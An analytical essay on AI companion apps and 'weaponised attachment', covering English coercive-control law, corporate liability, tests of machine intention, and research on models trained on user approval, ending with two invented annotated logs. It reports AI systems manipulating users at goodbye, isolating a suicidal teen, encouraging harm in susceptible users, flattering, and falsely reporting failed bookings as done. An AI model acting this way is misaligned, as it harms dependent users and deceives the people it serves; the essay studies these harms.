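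They draw several parallels with coercive control, including the messages some companions send when a user tries to say goodbye. Another parallel is with love-bombing, in which an abuser overwhelms a new partner with affection and attention to create early dependence. They cite a legal case against Replika alleging that it is designed to send very intimate messages early on to get users hooked.

Another is isolation. Adam Raine, an American teenager, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. McGlynn and colleagues quote ChatGPT telling him that it was "honestly wise to avoid opening up to your mom" about his pain. People would be alarmed to hear that a friend or partner had said this to a suicidal boy.

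These parallels point to different possible perpetrators. The love-bombing allegation concerns Luka because it says the company designed the messages for a purpose, though this is a claim in a lawsuit, not a finding. The Raine conversation is strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended. One conversation cannot establish that isolation was "designed to increase engagement", as McGlynn and colleagues describe it. A model that has learned to be endlessly supportive might side with a teenager against his family even if nobody planned it, and its developer could still be at fault for failing to foresee or prevent this.

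The public evidence of what Luka knows is better. According to McGlynn and colleagues, the company acknowledges that its user feedback system "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy". The company also reports that one of its safety methods worked reasonably well in short contexts, but it doesn't claim the same for long ones. Long contexts matter here because coercive control takes time and companion apps are meant for long relationships.

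### Section 76 and the chatbot

McGlynn and colleagues then ask whether section 76, the English coercive control offence, could apply. They think the conduct fits quite well, because a chatbot can manipulate someone repeatedly and the user can become anxious, depressed or isolated as a result. They overstate the evidence when they say chatbots "have been shown" to cause all these effects through coercive control, since a few lawsuits and a set of farewell messages cannot show that. The larger difficulties with applying section 76, however, are legal.

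The defendant and the victim must be "personally connected", for example as spouses, relatives or people in an intimate personal relationship. McGlynn and colleagues doubt that a relationship with a chatbot is personal or intimate in the legal sense, or that the law should treat it that way. A user who has spent two years with a Replika might disagree, but a court could convict on this basis only if it also accepted that the relationship was personal or intimate.

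The offence also requires a guilty mind. Even the "ought to know" test in section 76 presupposes a defendant who can know things, and a chatbot has no legal personality. McGlynn and colleagues consider asking what a chatbot knew or ought to have known to be at odds with how these machines work. For the same reason, they reject making the company liable for the chatbot's crime, as a shop owner can be for an employee's, because the chatbot would first have to commit a crime.

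A prosecutor could try to convict the company for its own conduct. In March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues described a rule called the identification doctrine, under which a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. A harmful policy or company culture was not enough. The rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their senior people are further from daily decisions.

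### What changed in 2026

English law on corporate guilt has since changed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Parliament relaxed the identification doctrine for economic crimes in December 2023. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the relaxed rule to all offences from 29 June 2026. An organisation now commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Senior managers include anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, which could well include the head of product at a companion app. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that having reasonable procedures is no defence for the company.

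The change makes little difference under section 76, because the senior manager must still commit the offence, and a head of product is not personally connected to the app's users. A harassment charge is more promising because it does not require a personal connection. Suppose the head of product reads hundreds of complaints that the companion keeps making sexual advances after users have told it to stop, and decides not to change it because those users spend more. A prosecutor could argue that the manager had knowingly continued a course of harassment, and that the company was therefore guilty too. The defence would reply that the manager had never contacted any of the users. Companies abroad may also escape liability, since section 250 does not apply if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and would not have been an offence there had the organisation itself carried it out.

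The law on chatbots has changed less. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act 2023 if it meets three conditions:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, not with one another
- it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers
- it does not generate pornography

Many companion apps could meet all three. Section 248 of the 2026 Act lets ministers extend the online safety rules to AI services, but only to deal with illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI in certain serious offences. A companion that tells a lonely man every evening how much it has missed him is unlikely to be producing illegal content. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, unless it lays draft regulations first. In November 2026, Ofcom, the regulator that would enforce such rules, published *Artificial Intimacy*,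 a discussion paper on AI companions.

Civil courts may be more willing to hold a company responsible for what its machines send. McGlynn and colleagues cite a case in which British Gas repeatedly sent threatening letters to a former customer, apparently because of a computer fault. The Court of Appeal held that the company could be liable for harassment, even though no employee seems to have wanted to threaten her.

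The High Court found that gambling companies had breached data protection law by using a man's data to encourage him to gamble more. It held that the standard for consent must be especially strict when the use of someone's data "proceeds from compromised autonomy". The same argument might apply to a companion app that used a dependent user's confidences to sell upgrades. A negligence claim would be harder, because courts have not yet established that chatbot providers owe users a duty of care, and emotional dependence may not count as a recognised psychiatric illness.

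### Does blaming the chatbot excuse its maker?

Calling a chatbot the perpetrator could be convenient for the company that made it, because a chatbot cannot pay damages or go to prison. "The AI manipulated her" leaves out whoever trained the chatbot, instructed it and took her money. Baroness Kidron told the House of Lords in March 2026 that for a family whose child has been entrapped by a chatbot, "there is no perpetrator to pursue", because the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

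Yvonne McDermott Rees, who co-wrote *Invisible No More*, is more worried about a different excuse, the industry's argument that abuse is "user misuse", which she describes in Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*. That argument fails if the chatbot made the sexual advance and the user had asked it to stop. Naming the chatbot as the driver of the abuse therefore clears the user of blame, and McDermott Rees holds the companies responsible because their design choices or weak safeguards make the abuse possible.

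This is a good reply if the law takes that second step. McGlynn and colleagues propose a new offence of dangerous deployment, for companies or people that release a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 18 March 2026 the Lords voted for a related offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026) reports that in April MPs rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots. The Bill's amendments went back to the Lords.

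McGlynn and colleagues compare their proposed offence of dangerous deployment to being in charge of a dangerous dog. A court can convict the dog's owner without deciding what the dog intended or whether the owner wanted it to bite. For the same reason, convicting a company of dangerous deployment would not show that anyone there had deliberately cultivated a user's attachment.

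## Can an AI system cultivate attachment on purpose?

Dangerous deployment could be an offence whatever anyone intended, but the thesis of weaponised attachment is a claim about purpose. When Replika told a user "I'll do anything to make you stay with me", a reader could take that line as evidence of:

- a conscious plan: the system understands that the user might leave, wants to prevent it, and picks these words to do so
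- a functional intention: the system produces the line because of an outcome, such as the user staying, and would produce something else if that outcome were already secured
- shaping by training: lines like this scored well in training, so the model now produces more of them, with no plan anywhere

More than one of these can be true, since training may give a system a functional intention. But training can also produce a habit without any aim. An AI companion that writes "don't go" at every goodbye, even when the user is just answering the door, may have only the habit.

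The evidence for a conscious plan is the weakest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Grindrod argues that a model's words do refer to things in the world. According to the overview, this would still leave open whether the model means anything by them. For example, "I'll miss you" could refer to a particular user without expressing any plan to keep that user.

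### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers can study manipulation without settling whether a machine has a mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say explicitly that their use of "intent" makes no claim about a system's mind or moral status. They were interested in manipulation that a system's designers had not intended, and they describe it along four axes:

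- Incentives: a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward in training. Rewarding a companion for long conversations gives it an incentive to make goodbyes difficult.
- Intent: the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
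- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these criteria into a single definition, because each causes problems. A system may have an incentive and never learn to act on it. A definition that leaves out intent will include accidents, such as a guilt-inducing reply that a model produces once while trying out random replies in training. But including intent requires measuring it, and researchers disagree on how. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) identifies the same problem of deciding what would count as a "planning process" in a machine. Hal Ashton, drawing on criminal law, proposes that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the system had alternatives, but would struggle to establish what it foresaw.

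It is hard to say whether a companion app's influence is covert. Someone who downloads an AI girlfriend expects affection and may want to become attached. They probably don't know whether the company chose this version because it kept people talking longest. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully agrees to it, but they leave open how much the person has to know. The answer could determine whether cultivating attachment through a companion app counts as manipulation.

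They also cite the philosopher Baron, who thinks a person can manipulate someone without being aware of it, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Baron's standard is close to the Scottish one for domestic abuse.

### Ward and colleagues' test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of intention that does not depend on what planning looks like. Roughly, an agent does something in order to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intended to get the money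 but not to destroy the car.

A hypothetical companion values a user's return the next evening at 10 points. When the user says goodnight, it can send a clinging message, which subtracts 1 point and gives a 0.6 chance of return, or a plain one, which subtracts nothing and gives a 0.4 chance.

| | Clinging message | Plain message | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return is uncertain | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Clinging |
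| Return is certain | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | Plain |

The companion stops clinging once the return is certain, so the return was its reason for clinging.

The formal definition is stricter about what gets guaranteed. It compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Suppose an agent follows policy π, and U is the total score it is trying to maximise. It intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e (one way that chance could turn out) if:

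1. there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, with e among the settings for O
2. there is an alternative policy π′ for which E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′ with Y fixed), where "fixed" means that each variable in Y takes, in its chosen settings, the value it would have had under π
3. no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies condition 2

The third condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car. It also excludes lucky results, as the companion example shows. Suppose that on four evenings in ten the user would return after either message, on two only after the clinging message, and on four after neither. This gives the same chances as before, 0.6 and 0.4. If the user's return is fixed on one of the two evenings when only clinging would bring it about, the plain message is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, as much as clinging. With nothing fixed,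 the plain message is worth only 4, so no smaller set would do. Fixing the return on the other of those two evenings instead has the same effect. Fixing the result on any of the remaining eight adds nothing, because both messages lead to the same result there.

Under this definition, the companion intentionally causes the user's return only on those two evenings. On the four evenings when the user was coming back anyway, it sends the same message for the same reason, but the message does not cause the return. The definition excludes those evenings because it does not cover trying to cause something without succeeding.

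So far the example shows only that the companion clings to bring the user back. Whether it also intends the user's *attachment* depends on how the clinging message works. Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended too, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans. Suppose the message brings the user back by deepening their attachment. If the attachment were already fixed at that deeper level, the plain message would work just as well and the companion would switch to it. The companion therefore intends the attachment as a means to the return. But if the message works through guilt alone, fixing the attachment changes nothing, and the companion still clings because that earns 5 points instead of 4. Any attachment that develops is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. An investigator who wants to show that the model deliberately cultivated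 attachment should therefore test for attachment as well as for return visits.

### Why a log cannot run the test

A log might show that a companion wrote "Please don't go" on Monday and that the user returned on Tuesday. The test depends on what the companion would have written on Monday if Tuesday's visit had been certain, which the log does not show. A simpler system that wrote "Please don't go" whenever a user wrote "goodnight" would leave the same log.

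Users sometimes come close to guaranteeing their return, for example by writing "back at eight, promise". If the companion clings less after such promises, that is weak evidence that it clings to secure a return. But users may break these promises, and the evenings when they make them may differ in other ways, such as how well the conversation went. Stronger evidence requires running the model again with one thing changed.

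Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, then a leading model, for intention. They usually cannot know what a system believes, so they also define intention by behaviour: a system intended an outcome if its behaviour changes when that outcome is already guaranteed. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

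A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence drew its attention to what the instructions were for, or led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

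The same thing could happen with a companion. "I'll definitely be back tomorrow" is a promise to return, but it is also affectionate, and the companion might answer more warmly for that reason alone.

### What happened when models trained on approval

An abuser may learn by trial and error what makes his partner stay, without planning it. Training on users' approval could work similarly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a model might learn to manipulate users this way.

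The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on that feedback. They used four kinds of conversation: therapy-style talk, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had worked.

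At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. Some had traits suggesting they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Any clue that distinguished the susceptible users was enough to produce this result, even if it did not describe them as gullible.

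Neither remedy tested was reliable. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxicity. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

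For weaponised attachment, the experiment is better evidence about exploitation than about cultivation. The simulated users were dependent from the start, and the model learned to exploit that dependence in conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, training was unstable and harm did not increase much. No real person took part or had a relationship with the model.

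It is also unclear whether the model had a functional intention. A learned association between signs of dependence and encouragement would be enough to make it treat dependent users differently, even though that treatment looks purposeful. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it often accepted deceiving the user for that supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They do not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

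### Later work on hearts and engagement

Companies have since published results from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's assistant to attract more heart reactions. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week later. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the ordinary version, though the absolute change was small, from about 10 per 10,000 messages to 13. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

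This version became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one, and the model learned to say goodbye as well as to be warm. In one conversation it repeatedly answered gibberish with "Bye!", which looks more like a habit than an attempt to get a heart.

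A companion that clings and one that keeps saying goodbye could therefore both come from training on users' affection. But a system can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When experimenters put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right. So knowing that a company rewarded attachment is not enough to conclude that its model pursues it.

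Meta has been more explicit about its social characters. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which they "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Paid reviewers ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used its predictions to help choose replies for training. After launch, they released eight versions and tested each for a week. Seven of the eight raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much users interacted with them).

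Meta's purpose was to increase engagement. It is unclear whether attachment was the means, because the tests did not measure attachment and were probably too short to show much of it. Some of the gains had other causes. For example, letting the characters generate pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and people may just have liked the pictures.

Competition for attention may also encourage dishonesty. In simulations reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win over social media audiences raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models misbehaved even when instructed to stay truthful. An operator's instruction to be honest would therefore be poor evidence that a companion was honest.

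### Could the clinginess come from somewhere else?

Flattery is the best-studied way models please their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The flattery also increased people's trust in the models. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around well-being, gives the usual explanation that models learn to affirm users because raters reward it.

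Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured flattery in three ways, which gave nine comparisons. Before any preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training increased flattery in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery seemed to come from the text the models first learned from and the example conversations their developers then trained them on.

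This makes reward a less certain explanation, although the evidence concerns flattery rather than attachment. It also does not contradict Williams or Han, whose models trained directly on feedback from real or simulated users. A companion might write "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" because lovers in novels and films often say such things, even if no one ever rewarded the model for saying them. Carroll and colleagues had already named imitation as the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative.

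A developer can also make a model more pleasing by choosing its personality. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warm made them give more wrong answers, especially when the user had stated a belief. A company that sincerely wants to build a kind companion could end up with one that tells people what they want to hear.

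*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists imitation, engagement targets and commercial incentives among the possible causes of harmful traits such as clinginess, but calls its causal claims speculative. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) call flattery a by-product of training, while others call it a deliberate business decision. They could both be right about the same model if flattery first appeared by accident and the company kept it because it was profitable.

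### Is "intention" the wrong word?

Some researchers object to attributing intentions to a system that predicts text. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes studies of AI "scheming" for describing models as having beliefs and goals when the findings don't justify it. Researchers in one study used the term "evaluation awareness" for models' better-than-chance ability to identify whether a transcript came from a test.

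Work on emotional manipulation also infers purpose from behavior. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models flatter users more when the conversation is emotional. It then states in its ethics section that the system "strategically adjusts its responses" to sustain engagement. That claim attributes a purpose to the system, but the extra flattery could equally be a pattern learned from human writing.

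The functional definition still holds, although the objection is right about careless wording. The model produces messages by predicting text, but that doesn't settle what the messages depend on. A chess program only calculates numbers, but assuming that it is protecting its king helps a player who wants to beat it. Similarly, if a companion clings in order to secure the user's return, it should stop clinging when the return is certain. Someone can test that prediction without deciding whether the companion has a mind, but until they do, saying that it clings "strategically" is a guess.

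Another objection is that a system can play a character without sharing the character's purpose. If a user asked for a jealous girlfriend, the system may say "don't go" because the character would, just as an actor can play Othello without wanting to kill anyone.

The test can separate some of these cases. If the character begs the user to stay no matter how certain the user is to return, the begging is part of the scene and not a way to bring the user back. But a role can also include a goal that the system actually pursues. GPT-4 was playing a game when it tried to make a user say "banana", and it still adjusted its hints to what the user had said. A companion instructed to play a girlfriend who stops the user from leaving could adjust its pleas in the same way, and the user would feel the same pressure. The purpose would then have come from whoever wrote the instructions.

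The harder, practical problem is that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. If a tester tells a companion that the user will certainly return, the companion may start playing a more secure girlfriend. The tester then cannot easily tell whether its behaviour changed because it lost its reason for clinging or only because it changed character. Repeating the test with many different wordings would help, because a real dependence on the outcome should appear with most of them.

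Finally, by the functional test, even a thermostat seems to intend to warm a room, because it turns on the heating when the room is cold and would not do so if the room were already warm. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems", but reply that attributing intention becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. They prove that the behavioural and formal definitions agree if the system always chooses the best available policy, however its circumstances change, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A thermostat can do only one thing in response to one number, whereas an AI companion that tried guilt, then flattery, then an unfinished story, depending on what had worked with this user before, would be much closer to a rational agent.

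There is no sharp line between the two, but the thermostat is a problem only if functional intention is meant to prove blame. A thermostat with a functional intention has done nothing wrong, and the same may be true of a companion. Finding a functional intention would still help anyone trying to protect users, because a system that pursues an outcome may find a new route when someone blocks the old one. If a developer trains a companion to stop saying "don't go", one with only a habit may stop, while one that pursues the user's return may start leaving stories unfinished at bedtime.

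## What would the pattern look like in a log?

Before researchers can rerun conversations to find out what an AI companion was pursuing, an annotator has to find the ones worth rerunning. The annotator reads each log and labels what happens in it, using signs that another reader would also recognise.

Loving or caring words alone are not enough to identify the pattern in a log. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), which examines how AI systems respond to coercive control against women, points out that a partner who wants to know where a woman is usually presents this as love, worry or protection rather than control. The annotator therefore has to look at what came before and after the caring words, as with a partner's phone messages.

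### Seven signs and their look-alikes

The research on abuse suggests seven stages. Each could appear in a companion's log, and each has at least one innocent look-alike.

| Stage | From a human abuser | From an AI companion | Sign in the log | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early intensity | Constant messages, gifts and declarations of love | Declares a special bond in the first sessions | The companion's affection runs ahead of the user's | The user declared love first, or chose a romantic character |
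| Drawing out private disclosures | Tells painful stories to get hers | Keeps asking about fears and losses, or invents its own | Personal questions that the user did not invite | The user came to talk about a bereavement |
| Claims of unique understanding | "Nobody else gets you" | The same claim, supported by details it has stored | A comparison with other people, in the companion's favour | "I understand", with no comparison |
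| Alternating warmth and withdrawal | Affection, then cruelty, then affection | Cold replies after the user disappoints it, warmth after an apology | The change depends on what the user did | An update, a memory failure or a message limit |
| Distance from other people | Criticises her friends, sulks when she goes out | Acts jealous, doubts friends' motives, suggests secrecy | It discourages contact that the user wanted | Advice to avoid someone who is hurting the user |
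| Pressure at exit | Begs or threatens when she tries to leave | Answers a goodbye with guilt, a teaser or a refusal | A new demand after a clear goodbye | Urging a suicidal user to stay and call for help |
| Use of the bond for gain | Gets money, secrecy or obedience | Ties affection to a purchase, more time or personal data | A request that relies on the bond and costs the user something | A price notice that every user sees |

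"Love-bombing" can refer to two of these stages. The charity Women's Aid uses it for early intensity. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *'Love-bombing' included in new CPS guidance on prosecuting abusive partners*, prosecutors in England and Wales use it for loving acts, such as sending flowers, that an abuser intersperses with other behaviour. An annotator needs a separate label for each stage, because an AI companion may be intensely warm from the start and never turn cold.

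It also matters whether the user or the chatbot first expressed attachment. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose logs showed delusional thinking and who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level. This looks more like the chatbot following the user than leading, although it may have brought up romance earlier. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations, so any devotion at the start of those conversations would have come from text the user supplied.

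*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 labels for how users behave towards Replika and Character.AI. One covers personal disclosures, such as trauma, money troubles or loneliness, but it does not record whether the companion had asked for them. To find evidence of cultivated attachment, an annotator has to label the companion's question as well as the user's answer. If the companion responds by describing its own unhappy childhood, that is stronger evidence than a question, because the childhood is invented. But if the user chose a character with a tragic past, both of them may be role-playing.

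Nguyen and colleagues use a label for unique understanding to mark users who say that the AI understands them better than people do, while Moore and colleagues use one to mark chatbots that make this claim themselves. A chatbot that only agrees after the user says it may be flattering them, but cultivation is more likely if the chatbot says it for weeks before the user does.

Withdrawal is easy to misread. When one user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, it asked about the user's name. The user angrily told it to "pretend" to be human for once. Replika's question was hurtful, but it looks like a memory failure, and nothing suggests that Replika would have become warmer if the user had given something up.

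When a companion distances a user from other people, it is useful to compare it with a more responsibly designed one. Knox and colleagues do this for jealousy, which they count as harmful if it isolates the user when the more responsible companion would not have done so. A responsible companion might well advise a woman not to tell a violent partner where she is staying, so that kind of secrecy would not count as harmful.

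Pressure at exit has the most precise labels. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sorted companions' manipulative replies to goodbyes into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving will hurt the companion
- pressing the user with questions
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
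- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

For comparison, their neutral reply wished the user a calm and peaceful day. A user's guilt about leaving is weaker evidence than any of these tactics. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about abandoning a companion. Some companions had said that being deleted would hurt them, but a user can also feel guilty without prompting.

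### Coercive control as a set of labels

In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) turned part of coercive control theory into labels for what an AI writes. They drew on Stark for isolation, secrecy, surveillance, dependency and loss of autonomy, and on social psychology for labels such as emotional manipulation. They studied whether an AI agent would help one person manipulate another, so their results are not direct evidence about an AI's own bond with a user.

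They wrote 110 prompts, half in the voice of a would-be manipulator, who might ask for help keeping someone "emotionally hooked on me", and half in the voice of a possible victim, who might ask whether it was safe to move a conversation to a private app. The prompts had five levels of difficulty, from direct emotional manipulation to coercion in several steps. The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a small model, and GPT-4o-mini judged its replies.

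The agent gave harmful help to 38 of 55 attackers (69%) and a harmful reply to 1 of 55 victims (2%). When given a general instruction to be safe, it still helped 60% of the attackers. In 40 short staged conversations, the agent helped 30% of the attackers and gave no harmful replies to the victims.

Tan and colleagues then added a filter that blocked attackers' replies if the judge scored them as harmful or found certain tactics in them. The same judge found no harmful help afterwards, which the design almost guarantees. Another judge, GPT-5.4, also found none, which is more informative.

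The two judges may agree more closely about the unfiltered replies than they appear to. GPT-5.4's figure for harmful replies to attackers is only 36.4%, but that row of results may cover attackers and victims together. The same row gives 48.2% for protective replies, which is impossible with 55 prompts but possible with 110. If the row covers both groups, GPT-5.4 found about 40 harmful replies in total, and GPT-4o-mini found 39.

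Three annotators who read 60 of the replies found harmful help hard to label. Their agreement was 0.49 for harmful help and 0.90 for refusals, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tan and colleagues think agreement on harmful help was lower partly because annotators had to judge the user's intent and where the relationship was heading. They also warn that their labels reflect their own cultural norms, and that secrecy or rapid intimacy may be normal elsewhere.

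When the filter no longer had information about the user's role, it blocked a helpful reply to a possible victim. The user had asked whether a chat partner who claimed to be the only one who understood them was being manipulative. The reply discussed exclusivity in detail, and the judge labelled it as exclusivity. This mistake would be a particular problem in companion logs, where a companion explaining love-bombing to a worried user could trigger it.

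The labels for isolation, exclusivity and emotional manipulation could apply to an AI companion's messages, but the labels for false identities and moving a target to another app mostly suit fraud.

### Why the order matters

Tan and colleagues observe that an agent may remember someone's weaknesses, schedule follow-up messages and make secrecy seem normal without doing harm at any single step. The harm comes from the combination. The thesis of weaponised attachment is more demanding, because it requires cultivation and then exploitation of the same bond. An annotator could apply it as four conditions:

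1. The companion did something that deepened the user's attachment or drew out a confidence.
2. Later, it used that same attachment or confidence to put pressure on the user.
3. The pressure was for something the user had refused or was reluctant to give.
4. Giving it was against the user's interests.

Warmth alone meets only the first condition. Nguyen and colleagues likewise hold that attachment, intimacy and affection can be meaningful to a user without causing harm.

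Pressure to stay is also not enough, on its own, to show that a companion deliberately cultivated attachment. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to AI companions after only four exchanges, in fresh conversations or from new accounts. A companion that replies "Please don't leave, I need you!" at that point is being manipulative, but it has had almost no time to build a bond.

Repetition is also not enough to establish the pattern. According to the CPS's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the English offence requires a person to behave in a controlling or coercive way "repeatedly or continuously". But a companion could send the same guilt-inducing goodbye every night without ever using any attachment it had cultivated.

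Affection that comes before a sales offer is also weak evidence by itself, because a companion is affectionate so often. If 30% of its messages are affectionate and these are scattered at random, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that at least one of the ten messages before an offer is affectionate, so almost every offer would appear to follow cultivation.

The annotator therefore needs a specific link between the two steps. The best link is a fear that the user confided and the companion later uses to pressure them, because few users share exactly the same fear and the log shows when the companion learned of it. A private nickname that appears only in requests for money would be weaker evidence. Affection that stops when the user refuses an upgrade and resumes when they buy it would also be weaker, though more convincing if it happened several times.

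Finding such links requires long, complete logs. The three-message window that Moore and colleagues used can show how a chatbot responds to a declaration of love, but not whether it uses something the user confided months earlier. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators read each transcript in chronological order, which is better suited to finding these links. But of the 63 people whose logs had usable timestamps, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. Another 37 people had donated only screenshots, which the researchers left out.

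The annotator also has to recognise fiction. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of role-played stories. In a story, a villain might blackmail the user's character with a secret the user invented for the plot. This would match the sequence exactly, but the user would have lost nothing outside the story.

### Two invented logs

The following two logs are invented. In both, Mara pays monthly for an AI companion called Robin, and the same four warm sentences appear on the same days.

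**First log**

| Day | What the log records | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mara mentions that her mother left when she was nine. Robin writes, "I'm so glad you told me," and asks whether she has talked to anyone else about it. | A disclosure that Robin did not ask for. The question points towards other people. |
| 16 | Mara complains that her friend Jo never listens. Robin writes, "I feel like I really know you," and asks whether Jo knows about her mother. | A claim of understanding, but not of unique understanding. |
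| 24 | Mara says goodnight before a weekend away with Jo. Robin writes, "I'll miss you this weekend. Have fun!" | Affection at exit without pressure. |
| 40 | Mara says she can't afford the subscription any more. Robin writes, "You mean so much to me," and explains how to cancel. | Affection without leverage. The operator loses a customer. |

**Second log**

| Day | What the log records | Annotation |
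|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mara mentions that her mother left when she was nine. Robin writes, "I'm so glad you told me," and asks what hurt most. Mara says that her mother packed while she was at school. | Robin draws out a more painful detail. A good listener might ask the same question. |
| 16 | Mara complains that her friend Jo never listens. Robin writes, "I feel like I really know you. Jo has never lost anyone." | A claim of special understanding and a mild attempt at distance. |
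| 24 | Mara says goodnight before a weekend away with Jo. Robin writes, "I'll miss you this weekend." On Monday it gives one-word answers until Mara apologises for going. | Withdrawal that ends when she gives way. A single case could be a fault. |
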